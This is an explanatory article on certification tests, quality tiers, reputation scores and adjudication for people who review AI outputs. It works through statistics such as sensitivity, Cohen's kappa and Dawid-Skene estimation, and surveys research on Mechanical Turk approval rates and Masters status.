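# Certification, quality tiers and reputation scores for people who review AI outputs

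## How reviewers of AI outputs are tested, graded, scored and overruled

Many organisations that use AI systems also rely on people to check the output. Translators correct machine translations, radiologists read mammograms that software has already analysed, teachers rescore machine-graded essays, and engineers check AI-written code before it enters a product. All of them are reviewers because they judge, correct, approve or reject an AI system's output.

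A review is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgment, which varies from person to person. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts assessed whether AI coding systems had met each of 365 requirements, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the items. Organisations therefore check the reviewers too, through certification before they start, quality tiers that determine who may do which work, reputation scores based on past decisions, and procedures for settling disputed decisions.

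### Four instruments in one team

Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to draft replies to customers' questions about refunds, deliveries and broken goods. Reviewers approve or reject each draft before it goes out. Most drafts are sound, but a few have faults, such as promising a refund that the retailer's policy does not allow.

Before Ana may review anything, the retailer tests her on known-answer items, which are drafts that senior staff have already established to be sound or faulty. She must pass to be certified and get work. The test measures what Ana can do on one day, when she knows she is being watched. Many employers instead certify people based on a professional qualification, a training course or a minimum amount of practice, without measuring how well they review.

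Quality tiers apply during the work. Ana starts in the lower tier with routine delivery questions, while senior reviewers handle large refunds. If a senior and a junior reviewer disagree, the senior's decision stands. The retailer can promote reviewers, which brings better pay, more interesting work and more authority, or demote them as a sanction. If it promotes people for speed or length of service, senior reviewers may be no more accurate than junior ones. Tiers can also set how thoroughly a draft is reviewed, so that a risky draft gets two reviewers and a harmless one gets a quick check.

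A reputation score is a number that the retailer computes from Ana's past decisions. The retailer can mix unmarked items with known answers into her queue and count how many she gets right, or it can count how often her decisions match her colleagues'. A good score may bring a bonus or give her vote more weight, and a bad one may end her access to work. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must attend remedial training.

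Adjudication settles a single decision. When Ana rejects a draft that Ben has approved, another person or a panel decides which of them to overrule. An appeal begins with a complaint, such as when a customer asks the retailer to reconsider a refused refund, or Ana contests a mark against her because she thinks the official answer was wrong. Neither procedure carries its own penalty, although the outcome may affect a reputation score. Both take a lot of time. The three experts in the study by Zhuge and colleagues spent an estimated 58 hours on their separate judgments and another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. For one coding system, one expert's initial judgments differed from that consensus on 23.8% of the items, while a majority vote of the three differed on only 6%. This comparison somewhat favors the majority vote, because the same three people produced the consensus.

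The known answers used to test reviewers also come from people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) explain in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that "gold" labels usually rest on agreement among experts or on extensive quality control, and that researchers who cannot afford experts approximate these labels by pooling the answers of several ordinary annotators. If the retailer turns adjudicated drafts into test items, an adjudicator's mistake will count against every candidate who later gets the item right.

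### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 drafts are faulty. A reviewer who approves every draft without reading it catches none of the faulty ones but is 99% accurate. Ana reads carefully. She catches 80 of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, which is 495 drafts, so her accuracy is just under 95%. If the retailer ranked reviewers by accuracy, Ana would rank below the reviewer who reads nothing.

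The remedy is to score reviewers separately on faulty and sound drafts. Sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer catches, which is 80% for Ana and zero for the reviewer who approves everything. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that a reviewer approves, which is 95% for Ana and 100% for the other reviewer. Even with Ana's respectable figures, only about one in seven of the drafts she rejects is faulty (80 out of 575), so an adjudicator who rechecks her rejections will spend most of the time on sound drafts.

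Ordinary work gives almost no information on sensitivity. A random sample of 200 drafts contains two faulty ones on average, and somebody has to find them before anyone can tell whether Ana missed them. This is the main reason for planting known errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test twelve experts with teaching experience who checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid planted errors and 80 scores that were about right. The experts knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They did better than guessing but were far from dependable, as their ratings put a planted error and a correct score in the right order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

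Rare faults are harder to spot as well as harder to count. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A certification test in which half the drafts are faulty may therefore overstate how many faults a reviewer will catch in a queue where only 1% of drafts are faulty.

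Measuring a reviewer's sensitivity precisely takes many planted faults. If Ana catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her true sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%; if she catches 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Judging a radiologist is slow for the same reason, since a radiologist sees few cancers in a year. Reviewers who respond strategically to being checked need even more checks, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) shows.

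### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When nobody has established the right answer, organisations often use inter-rater agreement instead, the rate at which reviewers make the same decision. Suppose Ana and Ben review the same 100 drafts.

| | Ben approves | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 drafts out of 100. But two people who each approve 93% of drafts would agree most of the time even if they handed out their approvals at random. Random approvals would coincide on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the drafts and random rejections on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, which makes 87%. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the most that the difference could have been:

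κ = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If faulty drafts had been as common as sound ones, with 45 joint approvals, 45 joint rejections and the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so kappa differs only because the mix of drafts does.

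Kappa can be close to zero even when raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. They agreed 97% of the time on one item, but Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) was 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. Two published scales for interpreting kappa do not help much with this because they make no allowance for how rare the faults are. A common one labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while a stricter one by Mary McHugh, set out in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, labels 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate" and reserves "strong" for 0.80 and above.

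Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that reviewers with a low kappa may still be accurate, and that those with a high one may not be. Their example of the first point is a task where 95% of items belong to one category and two annotators are each right 90% of the time. They calculate a kappa of −0.05, but they use 90% as the rate at which the two annotators agree. If the annotators make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25, which is still low for two fairly accurate people. The second point is hard to fault, because two annotators who make the same mistake agree, and two who are always wrong have a kappa of 1.

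### What a certification test can and cannot tell apart

Suppose the retailer's test has 20 known-answer items and a pass mark of 18. If a candidate has the same chance *p* of getting each item right, independently of the others, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* right answers out of *n* is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A candidate who is right 80% of the time has a 13.7% chance of scoring 18, 5.8% of scoring 19 and 1.2% of scoring 20, and so passes about 21% of the time. A candidate who is right 95% of the time passes about 92% of the time.

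One in five of the weaker candidates passes the test, and one in thirteen of the stronger ones fails. Retakes let more weak candidates through. Given three attempts with new items of the same kind, a candidate who judges 80% of items correctly will pass at least once about half the time, without any improvement in skill.

A longer test helps a good deal, but only with candidates whose accuracy is some way from the pass mark. With 100 items and a pass mark of 90, the candidate with 80% accuracy has about a 0.6% chance of passing, and the one with 95% accuracy has about a 99% chance. A candidate who is right exactly 90% of the time has a 68% chance of passing the short test and a 58% chance of passing the long one, and no test of practical length will make that candidate's result predictable.

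The choice of items matters at least as much as their number. If the retailer fills its 20-item test with drafts drawn at random from its ordinary queue, where 1% are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything passes 99.9% of the time. With ten faulty drafts and ten sound ones, that reviewer scores 10 and fails. Better still, the retailer can set separate pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, but the test must then be longer because each mark rests on only half the items.

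### Weighting votes by reputation

When several reviewers check the same draft, their answers have to be combined, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. Suppose three reviewers check a batch of drafts for hard refund cases, half of them faulty. Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo 60% each. Each is equally accurate on faulty and sound drafts, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%), when Ana and one of the others are right (43.2%), or when Ana is wrong and both others are right (3.6%). The total is 79.2%, so the retailer gets almost eleven percentage points less accuracy from the majority vote than from Ana alone.

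A reputation score can fix this if it sets the weight of each vote. The best weight for a reviewer with accuracy *p* is the logarithm of the odds of being right, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Ana's accuracy of 0.9 gives her a weight of 2.20, and Ben and Cleo's accuracy of 0.6 gives them 0.41 each. Their combined weight is only 0.81, so Ana wins any disagreement and the team is again right 90% of the time. It would take six reviewers as accurate as Ben, all agreeing, to outvote her.

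In this case, weighting gives the same result as a tier system in which the senior reviewer's word is final. But such a system ignores the juniors' judgments, which is sensible only if the juniors know very little. For example, if the senior's accuracy is 0.8 and each junior's is 0.7, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two juniors outweigh the senior when they agree. Following the weights then gives the right answer 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% if the senior always prevails.

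All this assumes that the retailer knows how accurate its reviewers are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the true answers. It dealt with patient records, in which several doctors may note different things about the same patient. To apply the method, the retailer would first treat the majority's answer on each draft as provisionally correct. It would then count how often each reviewer departs from that answer, separately for faulty and sound drafts, and use these counts as provisional error rates. Next it would re-estimate the probable answers, giving more weight to reviewers with low error rates, and use the new answers to correct the error rates. It would repeat these last two steps until the figures stop changing. The data-labelling company Toloka offers the method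 as ready-made software.

Reviewers' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree with one another. In the refund batch, Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of drafts and with Cleo on 58%, while Ben and Cleo agree on only 52%. For two independent reviewers of this simple kind, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one gives the same number as doing that to each reviewer's accuracy and multiplying the results. For Ana and Ben, 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16 = (2 × 0.9 − 1) × (2 × 0.6 − 1). Three agreement rates therefore give three equations for three unknown accuracies. To find Ana's, multiply the numbers for her two pairs and divide by the number for Ben and Cleo. This gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 also solve the equations, and only the assumption that most reviewers do better than chance rules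 them out.

The full method also accounts for reviewers who lean towards one answer, and for how common faults are. Passonneau and Carpenter give a worked example that applies directly to reviewing drafts. Suppose that 20% of drafts are faulty. Two reviewers, with sensitivities of 75% and 65% and specificities of 60% and 70%, call a draft faulty. A third, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, calls it sound. The majority calls the draft faulty, but given the reviewers' error rates and the share of drafts that are faulty, the chance that it is faulty is only 11%.

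The method's weak point is its assumption that reviewers make their errors independently. Suppose that Cleo stops reading the drafts and copies Ben. The two now agree on every draft, and each still agrees with Ana on 58%. The same equations now give Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 100% and Ana, the best reviewer in the team, 58%. A retailer that paid or weighted its reviewers by these estimates would be rewarding the copying. Real reviewers seldom copy each other so completely, but the estimates can also be wrong when the same things mislead several reviewers.

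Majority voting can increase the share of faults that reviewers miss when faults are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous images, and majority votes of seven students missed more. If the typical reviewer is more likely than not to miss a fault, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

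The AI system itself can also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes, because they all see the same fluent text and may all be inclined to believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. Ana makes an error of commission if she approves a refund promise even though the policy open on her screen forbids it. She makes an error of omission if a customer mentions that a heater caught fire and she doesn't raise an alarm because the AI system didn't. If Ben and Cleo are inclined the same way, they will agree with her, and neither kappa nor Dawid and Skene's method will reveal the mistake. Known-answer items will, provided that the planted drafts are as persuasive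 as the AI system's real mistakes.

### Selecting better reviewers and making reviewers better

An organisation can raise the quality of its reviewing by changing who reviews or by changing how well they review. To an outsider, the two often produce the same figures. Suppose that half the applicants to the retailer are right 80% of the time and half are right 95% of the time, for an average accuracy of 87.5%. After the 20-item test, about 82% of those admitted come from the stronger half, and the team's average accuracy is 92%. No reviewer has improved. The average is higher because the retailer turned away 43% of the applicants, which it can do only while there are others to take their place.

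Organisations seem to rely more on selecting reviewers than on training them, at least in the related field of labelling data for language technology. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduce datasets, found that 26% filtered annotators by their record on past tasks, 18% trained them and 8% mentioned giving them feedback. The survey suggests that a lot of training probably goes unreported. A newer survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), records screening (qualification tests or past acceptance rates) separately from training (practice rounds or calibration sessions).

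The same procedure may both train and test reviewers. In *Cicero* (2018), a crowdsourcing system in which workers argue with each other over the right answer, newcomers took a quiz that gave feedback after each reply. Those who scored below a threshold could repeat the training a limited number of times, with the questions in a new order. Some of those who passed had presumably learned the rules, but others may have remembered the answers or got lucky, and the pass rate doesn't show how many did each. Showing that training works requires comparing similar people with and without it, or the same people before and after it on new questions.

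Researchers have run some tests of this sort on planted items, because these change the reviewer's experience as well as measuring it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. In one condition, they added 50 displays throughout the task that all contained a T and came with feedback. The students then found more of the real targets, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%, which suggests that they were searching better and not just saying yes more readily. In a second experiment, with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted items contained the matching target. If this carries over to text, a retailer that plants only wrong delivery dates will get reviewers who are better at spotting those, but not necessarily other errors.

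The wider evidence on planting known targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments, bursts of known targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. Its own finding, that stable differences between people predict who will find rare targets, favours selecting people for the task. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

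Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform, where 290 users competed for small prizes by classifying blood cells. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, which runs the platform. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. Among the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, mostly because they became more willing to say "cancerous". Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

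The same experiment suggests a way to get better decisions without changing the reviewers. Some users gave probabilities, while others answered yes or no. The researchers corrected the probabilities with a formula that multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, estimating both numbers from the known-answer images. With the unbalanced feedback, pooled yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells. Probabilities corrected first for each user and then again after pooling missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The improvement came from the second correction. The first correction alone raised individual users' misses to around 60%.

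Automation bias has proved harder to train away. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians with sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. The training may well have reduced the bias, but a large effect remained. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that experience weakens the bias in radiologists without removing it.

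An organisation that gives reviewers better tools can easily mistake their greater confidence for greater accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. With the standard display, a long list of the system's steps, participants missed small errors that mattered. A new display showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the system had made. Participants found errors faster with it and reported more confidence in their judgments, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

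## Approval ratings and status levels on Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where companies and researchers paid people small sums for small tasks, such as tagging photos, filling out surveys or judging computer-written texts. Amazon launched it in 2005. At its peak it reportedly had more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026.

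Mechanical Turk had a reputation score, called the approval rate, and a quality tier, called Masters status. Researchers who relied on its workers tested both repeatedly. Most of these tests involved survey answers and only a few involved judgments of AI outputs, and the results sometimes differed between the two kinds of work.

### How the ratings worked

Companies and researchers, known as requesters, posted tasks at a fixed price and approved or rejected each submission. A worker whose submission was rejected was not paid for it, and their approval rate fell. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) defines this rate as the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters approved. Requesters could not look up an individual's rate. They could only set a threshold, 95% by default, and the platform blocked workers below it from the task. Some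 requesters also required a minimum number of completed tasks.

Amazon gave Masters status to workers who had shown "excellence across a wide range of tasks", according to the definition quoted by Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*. It identified them by using software to analyse workers' performance, and required them to keep passing its statistical monitoring. The definition leaves out what the software measured and what standard workers had to meet. A requester who wanted only Masters paid a fee of 5% of the workers' reward on top of the usual fee, which was 40% for all but the smallest batches.

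Amazon's *Participation Agreement* describes the site as a venue and disclaims any involvement in the tasks unless Amazon is the requester. A worker who thought a rejection was unfair apparently had to take it up with the requester. Workers also rated requesters on outside sites such as Turkopticon, so that others could avoid requesters who rejected good work.

Researchers have also used these filters to choose judges of machine-generated text and images. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) limited the judging of computer-written summaries to workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) tried several filters on judges of generated images and chose to require Masters status. They also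 surveyed 37 papers on image generation. Only 20 used human judges, and most of those did not report which filters they had applied.

### What the filters did for survey answers

The case for the approval rate rested largely on experiments that Peer and colleagues published in 2014. They recruited 694 American workers, 458 with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower ones, to fill out personality questionnaires. Most of the workers also got attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will answer correctly. One asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Only 2.6% of the high-rated workers failed any check, compared with 33.9% of the low-rated ones. The high-rated workers also answered more consistently, and giving them attention checks did not improve their data. Peer and colleagues concluded that a requester could rely on reputation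 alone.

Their second experiment was meant to compare workers with approval ratings above 95% to workers with ratings below 90%. They recruited 537 high-rated workers in less than two days, but only about 30 low-rated workers in ten days, even with higher pay and daily reposting, so they gave up on the comparison. Workers with low ratings were evidently rare or no longer active.

By 2022, many careless workers met the 95% threshold. CloudResearch, a company that helped academics run studies on Mechanical Turk, had built its own reputation system using test questions, technical signs such as a suspicious location, and researchers' lists of workers they did not want back. It had vetted about 165,000 workers, approving roughly 100,000 and blocking the rest. For *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) recruited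 about 300 approved workers, about 300 blocked workers, and about 300 who met the usual standard of a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks.

The standard group generally fell between the other two. Approved workers passed an average of 3.87 of the four attention checks, standard workers 3.42 and blocked workers 3.02. When asked what they would pay for a soda, 3% of the approved group, 19% of the standard group and 36% of the blocked group named a price above $20. Some of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, which had an interest in the result, although the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The evidence against relying on the approval rate does not depend on how good the company's product was. Only 72% of the workers who met the usual standard passed every check, compared with 80% to 90% in earlier years.

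Shimoni and Axelrod collected data from 1,331 workers between May and September 2024. In the main experiment, 305 workers faced no filter, 296 had an approval rate of at least 95%, and 59 were Masters. All of them rated eight statements about their mobile phone use, and a paraphrase of each, on a seven-point scale. If a careful person's answers vary from one statement to the next, their ratings of the statements will correlate strongly with their ratings of the paraphrases. The correlation will be near zero for somebody who picks 5 or 6 at random throughout.

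The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters. It was 0.11 for workers recruited without a filter, and not significantly higher for those who met the 95% threshold. At least 90% of Masters passed all five attention checks, compared with fewer than 20% of the workers in each of the other two groups. Almost everyone passed the check that involved subtracting 12 from 17. The hardest check required strong disagreement with the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. A second experiment with 647 new workers and a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results.

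Masters were also older than the other workers, at about 45 on average compared with 33 or 34, and probably had far more practice at filling out surveys. Practice may help a worker spot an attention check, but it is harder to see how it would produce matching answers to scattered paraphrases of a question without some reading. The experiment cannot show whether Amazon's monitoring made people careful or selected those who already were. This hardly mattered to a requester, provided enough Masters were available. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 161 in all and did not know how many more there were. Of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, only one asked for Masters, while two-thirds set no filter and about a quarter used an approval threshold of around 95%.

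*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) found that Mechanical Turk workers tended to answer contradictory statements the same way, even when they were filtered by approval rate and experience. Kay wrote 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", and gave them to 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific, 400 unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers, and 600 Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks. People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the correlation between the two should be negative. It was significantly negative for 21 pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific, but significantly positive for 26 pairs on Mechanical Turk, both with and without the filter.

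Workers who give the same answer throughout a survey can produce a positive correlation between opposite statements, which random noise alone would not. If one worker ticks "agree" all the way down the page and another ticks "disagree", then agreeing that one talks a lot goes together with agreeing that one rarely talks. Enough such workers will outweigh the careful ones. Kay then removed everybody who had answered too fast, given the same answer to more than half the survey in a row, or missed two or more of four direct instructions. This removed 61% of the filtered sample, but seven pairs still had a significant positive correlation. Only the pair about being a Democrat and being a Republican had become significantly negative.

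Shimoni and Axelrod recommend some Mechanical Turk workers and Kay advises against the platform altogether, but the two studies tested different filters.

| | Shimoni and Axelrod | Kay |
|---|---|---|
| Filters compared | None; approval of at least 95%; Masters | None; approval above 95% with over 500 tasks |
| Measure | One person's answers to a statement and its paraphrase | Many people's answers to contradictory statements |
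| Effect of the approval threshold | No significant improvement | Data still unusable |
| Masters | Careful and consistent | Not tested |

Only one filter was nearly the same in Kay's study and in Shimoni and Axelrod's, and both found that it did not work. Their measures differ, but a worker who gives much the same answer to everything does badly on both. Kay also calculated correlations within each person, which is closer to Shimoni and Axelrod's approach. Nearly half of the unfiltered workers answered contradictory statements in the same direction, as did 43% of the filtered ones, compared with 1% on Connect. The evidence does not support extending Kay's conclusion to Masters, whom Kay treated only as a sign that the average worker was not very good.

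### Why nearly everyone had a good rating

A worker's approval rate depends on how often they do careless work and how often requesters reject it. Suppose one worker is careless on half of her tasks and another on 1%, and requesters reject one careless submission in 20. Their expected approval rates are 97.5% and 99.95%. Both exceed a 95% threshold, although the first worker is careless fifty times as often.

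Requesters rejected only 0.5% of 40 million tasks that went through CloudResearch, according to figures cited by Hauser and colleagues. Nearly half of the researchers who used the service had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. The low rejection rate probably overstates the quality of the work, since studies of survey data typically find that 8% to 12% of responses are careless.

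Requesters had sensible reasons for this leniency. Many university ethics boards do not let researchers withhold payment from participants. Checking work takes time, and wrongly rejecting it punishes someone who did the task in good faith. Shimoni and Axelrod add that a requester who rejected a lot of work would get a bad reputation among workers and have trouble recruiting. The requester faced all these difficulties, while other requesters got most of the benefit of a more accurate approval rate. CloudResearch's exclusion lists worked better partly because a researcher could pay a careless worker, avoid a dispute and still warn other researchers.

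In Kay's data, more workers failed the screening in the filtered sample (61%) than in the unfiltered one (47%). Many workers in the filtered sample had presumably received hundreds of approvals while working carelessly. The two samples were seven months apart, which may account for some of the difference.

Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons?*, collected data from 1,875 workers in five studies. Requesters rated workers so generously that only ratings at the very top of the scale and markers of status could tell them apart. Matherly therefore advised requiring an approval rating of 99% instead of 95%. Shimoni and Axelrod made a similar suggestion but did not test it. The 24 Masters they asked reported an average approval rate of 99.67%, or about one rejection in 300 tasks. Such self-reports can be unreliable. In the first experiment by Peer and colleagues, 36% of the workers below 95%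 claimed to be above it.

A very high threshold can exclude careful workers through bad luck, and it shrinks the pool. A worker with 200 submissions drops to 98.5% if a single requester unfairly rejects three of them. Hauser and colleagues tried to recruit a group with 99% approval and 1,000 completed tasks, and found fewer than 3,500 such workers on the platform. They did not interpret this group's answers because nearly all of its members already belonged to CloudResearch's approved or blocked groups.

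Rejections are even weaker evidence of a worker's ability to judge AI outputs. A requester who asks whether a summary is coherent usually has no correct answer to check the worker's against. Without one, the requester can still catch a worker who skips the instructions or finishes in four seconds, but not one who reads the summary and misjudges it.

### Filters for judges of AI outputs

Zhang and colleagues put 200 workers who had already met the 99% threshold through a series of tests to find reliable judges of summaries. After training with definitions and worked examples, the workers judged summaries of three articles on yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary could be found in the article. The researchers compared the answers with their own and sorted the workers into four grades. Gold workers made no mistakes, silver workers one, and bronze workers more than one.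 Workers who failed an attention check, which told them which answers to select, went into the block grade.

Sixty-two workers, or 31%, were in the block grade despite a 99% approval rate. Eight workers earned gold, 18 earned silver and 112 earned bronze. The 26 gold and silver workers could go on to an endurance task, in which they rated 40 summaries from one to ten on how well they captured the important points of an article. Twelve finished it, four of them gold and eight silver. The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who finished.

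Anyone who completed the endurance task passed, so it measured persistence. One of the twelve workers submitted most of their scores in less time than it takes to read the article. The group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that works with any number of raters), was 0.396 with this worker included and 0.454 without them.

Zhang and colleagues stress that their workers agreed with each other more than three researchers in the field did on the same task. The best-matched pair of workers had a kappa of 0.55, while the researchers reached 0.268. But twelve workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three, so the workers had many more chances to produce a high-scoring pair by luck.

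The comparison with ordinary workers is more convincing. In a final task, judges rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the twelve selected workers completed it, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534. Another 276 workers who had not gone through the tests reached 0.080, barely better than chance. The researchers also tried to improve the ordinary workers' ratings afterwards with MACE, a statistical method similar to Dawid and Skene's. With a strict cutoff, MACE raised alpha to 0.754 but kept fewer than 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks without any ratings.

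None of this showed that the selected workers' judgments were correct. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' scores on 50 of the questions with those of experts. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean that both groups put the summaries in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have agreed with the experts fairly well or tended to rank the summaries in the opposite order. Workers from CloudResearch had a similar correlation with the experts, 0.08, even though they agreed with one another almost as well as the selected workers did. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same questions. The tests had selected people who judged alike, and the researchers conclude that the workers needed further training in correctness.

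Otani and colleagues compared four combinations of filters by running the same task with each. Every worker also had to be an adult willing to see potentially offensive content. The task used 200 captioned pictures, half real photographs and half generated by the AI system Stable Diffusion. Three workers rated each picture from one to five on whether it looked real or AI-generated, and on how well it matched its caption.

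| Filter | Agreement on realism (alpha) | Agreement on caption (alpha) | Median seconds per task | Realism score, generated images | Realism score, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% approval and over 5,000 tasks | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, plus a three-question skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
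| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Workers chosen only for their approval rate and experience did worst. They worked the fastest and hardly agreed at all. This counts against Matherly's advice to require a 99% approval rate, at least for this kind of work. Workers with Masters status agreed most. Adding a skills test improved agreement about captions but slowed recruitment.

Otani and colleagues report only agreement as a measure of quality for these groups, but their figures also allow a rough check on correctness, because half of the pictures were real photographs. The workers chosen for approval rate and experience scored real photos 0.97 points above generated images. The gap was 1.60 points with the location filter and 1.93 for Masters. The ideal gap is unknown, since a generated image can look perfectly real, but the groups that agreed more also told the two kinds of picture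 apart better. Zhang and colleagues could not show this for their judges of summaries.

Masters agreed less when they rated images made from difficult prompts. When Otani and colleagues had them rate images made from ordinary captions, their agreement (alpha) was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for the match with the caption. On deliberately difficult prompts, with rare words, misspellings and long descriptions, it fell to 0.13 and 0.19. The researchers think that people find it hard to rate images that have failed badly.

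Chiang and Lee had a lower opinion of Masters. Their workers marked the words in a short text that supported a given answer, which researchers use as a standard for judging AI systems' explanations. When the required approval rate was 80%, about 17% of submissions in one of the two sets of texts had no words marked, although the instructions warned that the requester would reject these. When it was 95%, the share was about 1.7%. The higher threshold therefore screened out the most blatant neglect. But Chiang and Lee found plainly bad work at every threshold, such as marking only the first word or picking words like "the" at random, and some Masters produced it consistently. They judged this by reading the submissions and give no count, so their result cannot be compared with the figures from Otani and colleagues.

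*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) compared Masters with workers who had passed a test designed for the job, which was labelling photographs of cattle. Unlike a survey, this job had right answers, though it was not a review of AI outputs. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane was visible near a cow's hindquarters. In the hard task, they labelled a picture as showing one cow mounting another, or chose one of four labels for the number of cows and how much of them was hidden. Each task had its own entry test of ten or seven pictures. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers combined their answers using Dawid and Skene's method.

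| Workers admitted | Accuracy on easy task | Accuracy on hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

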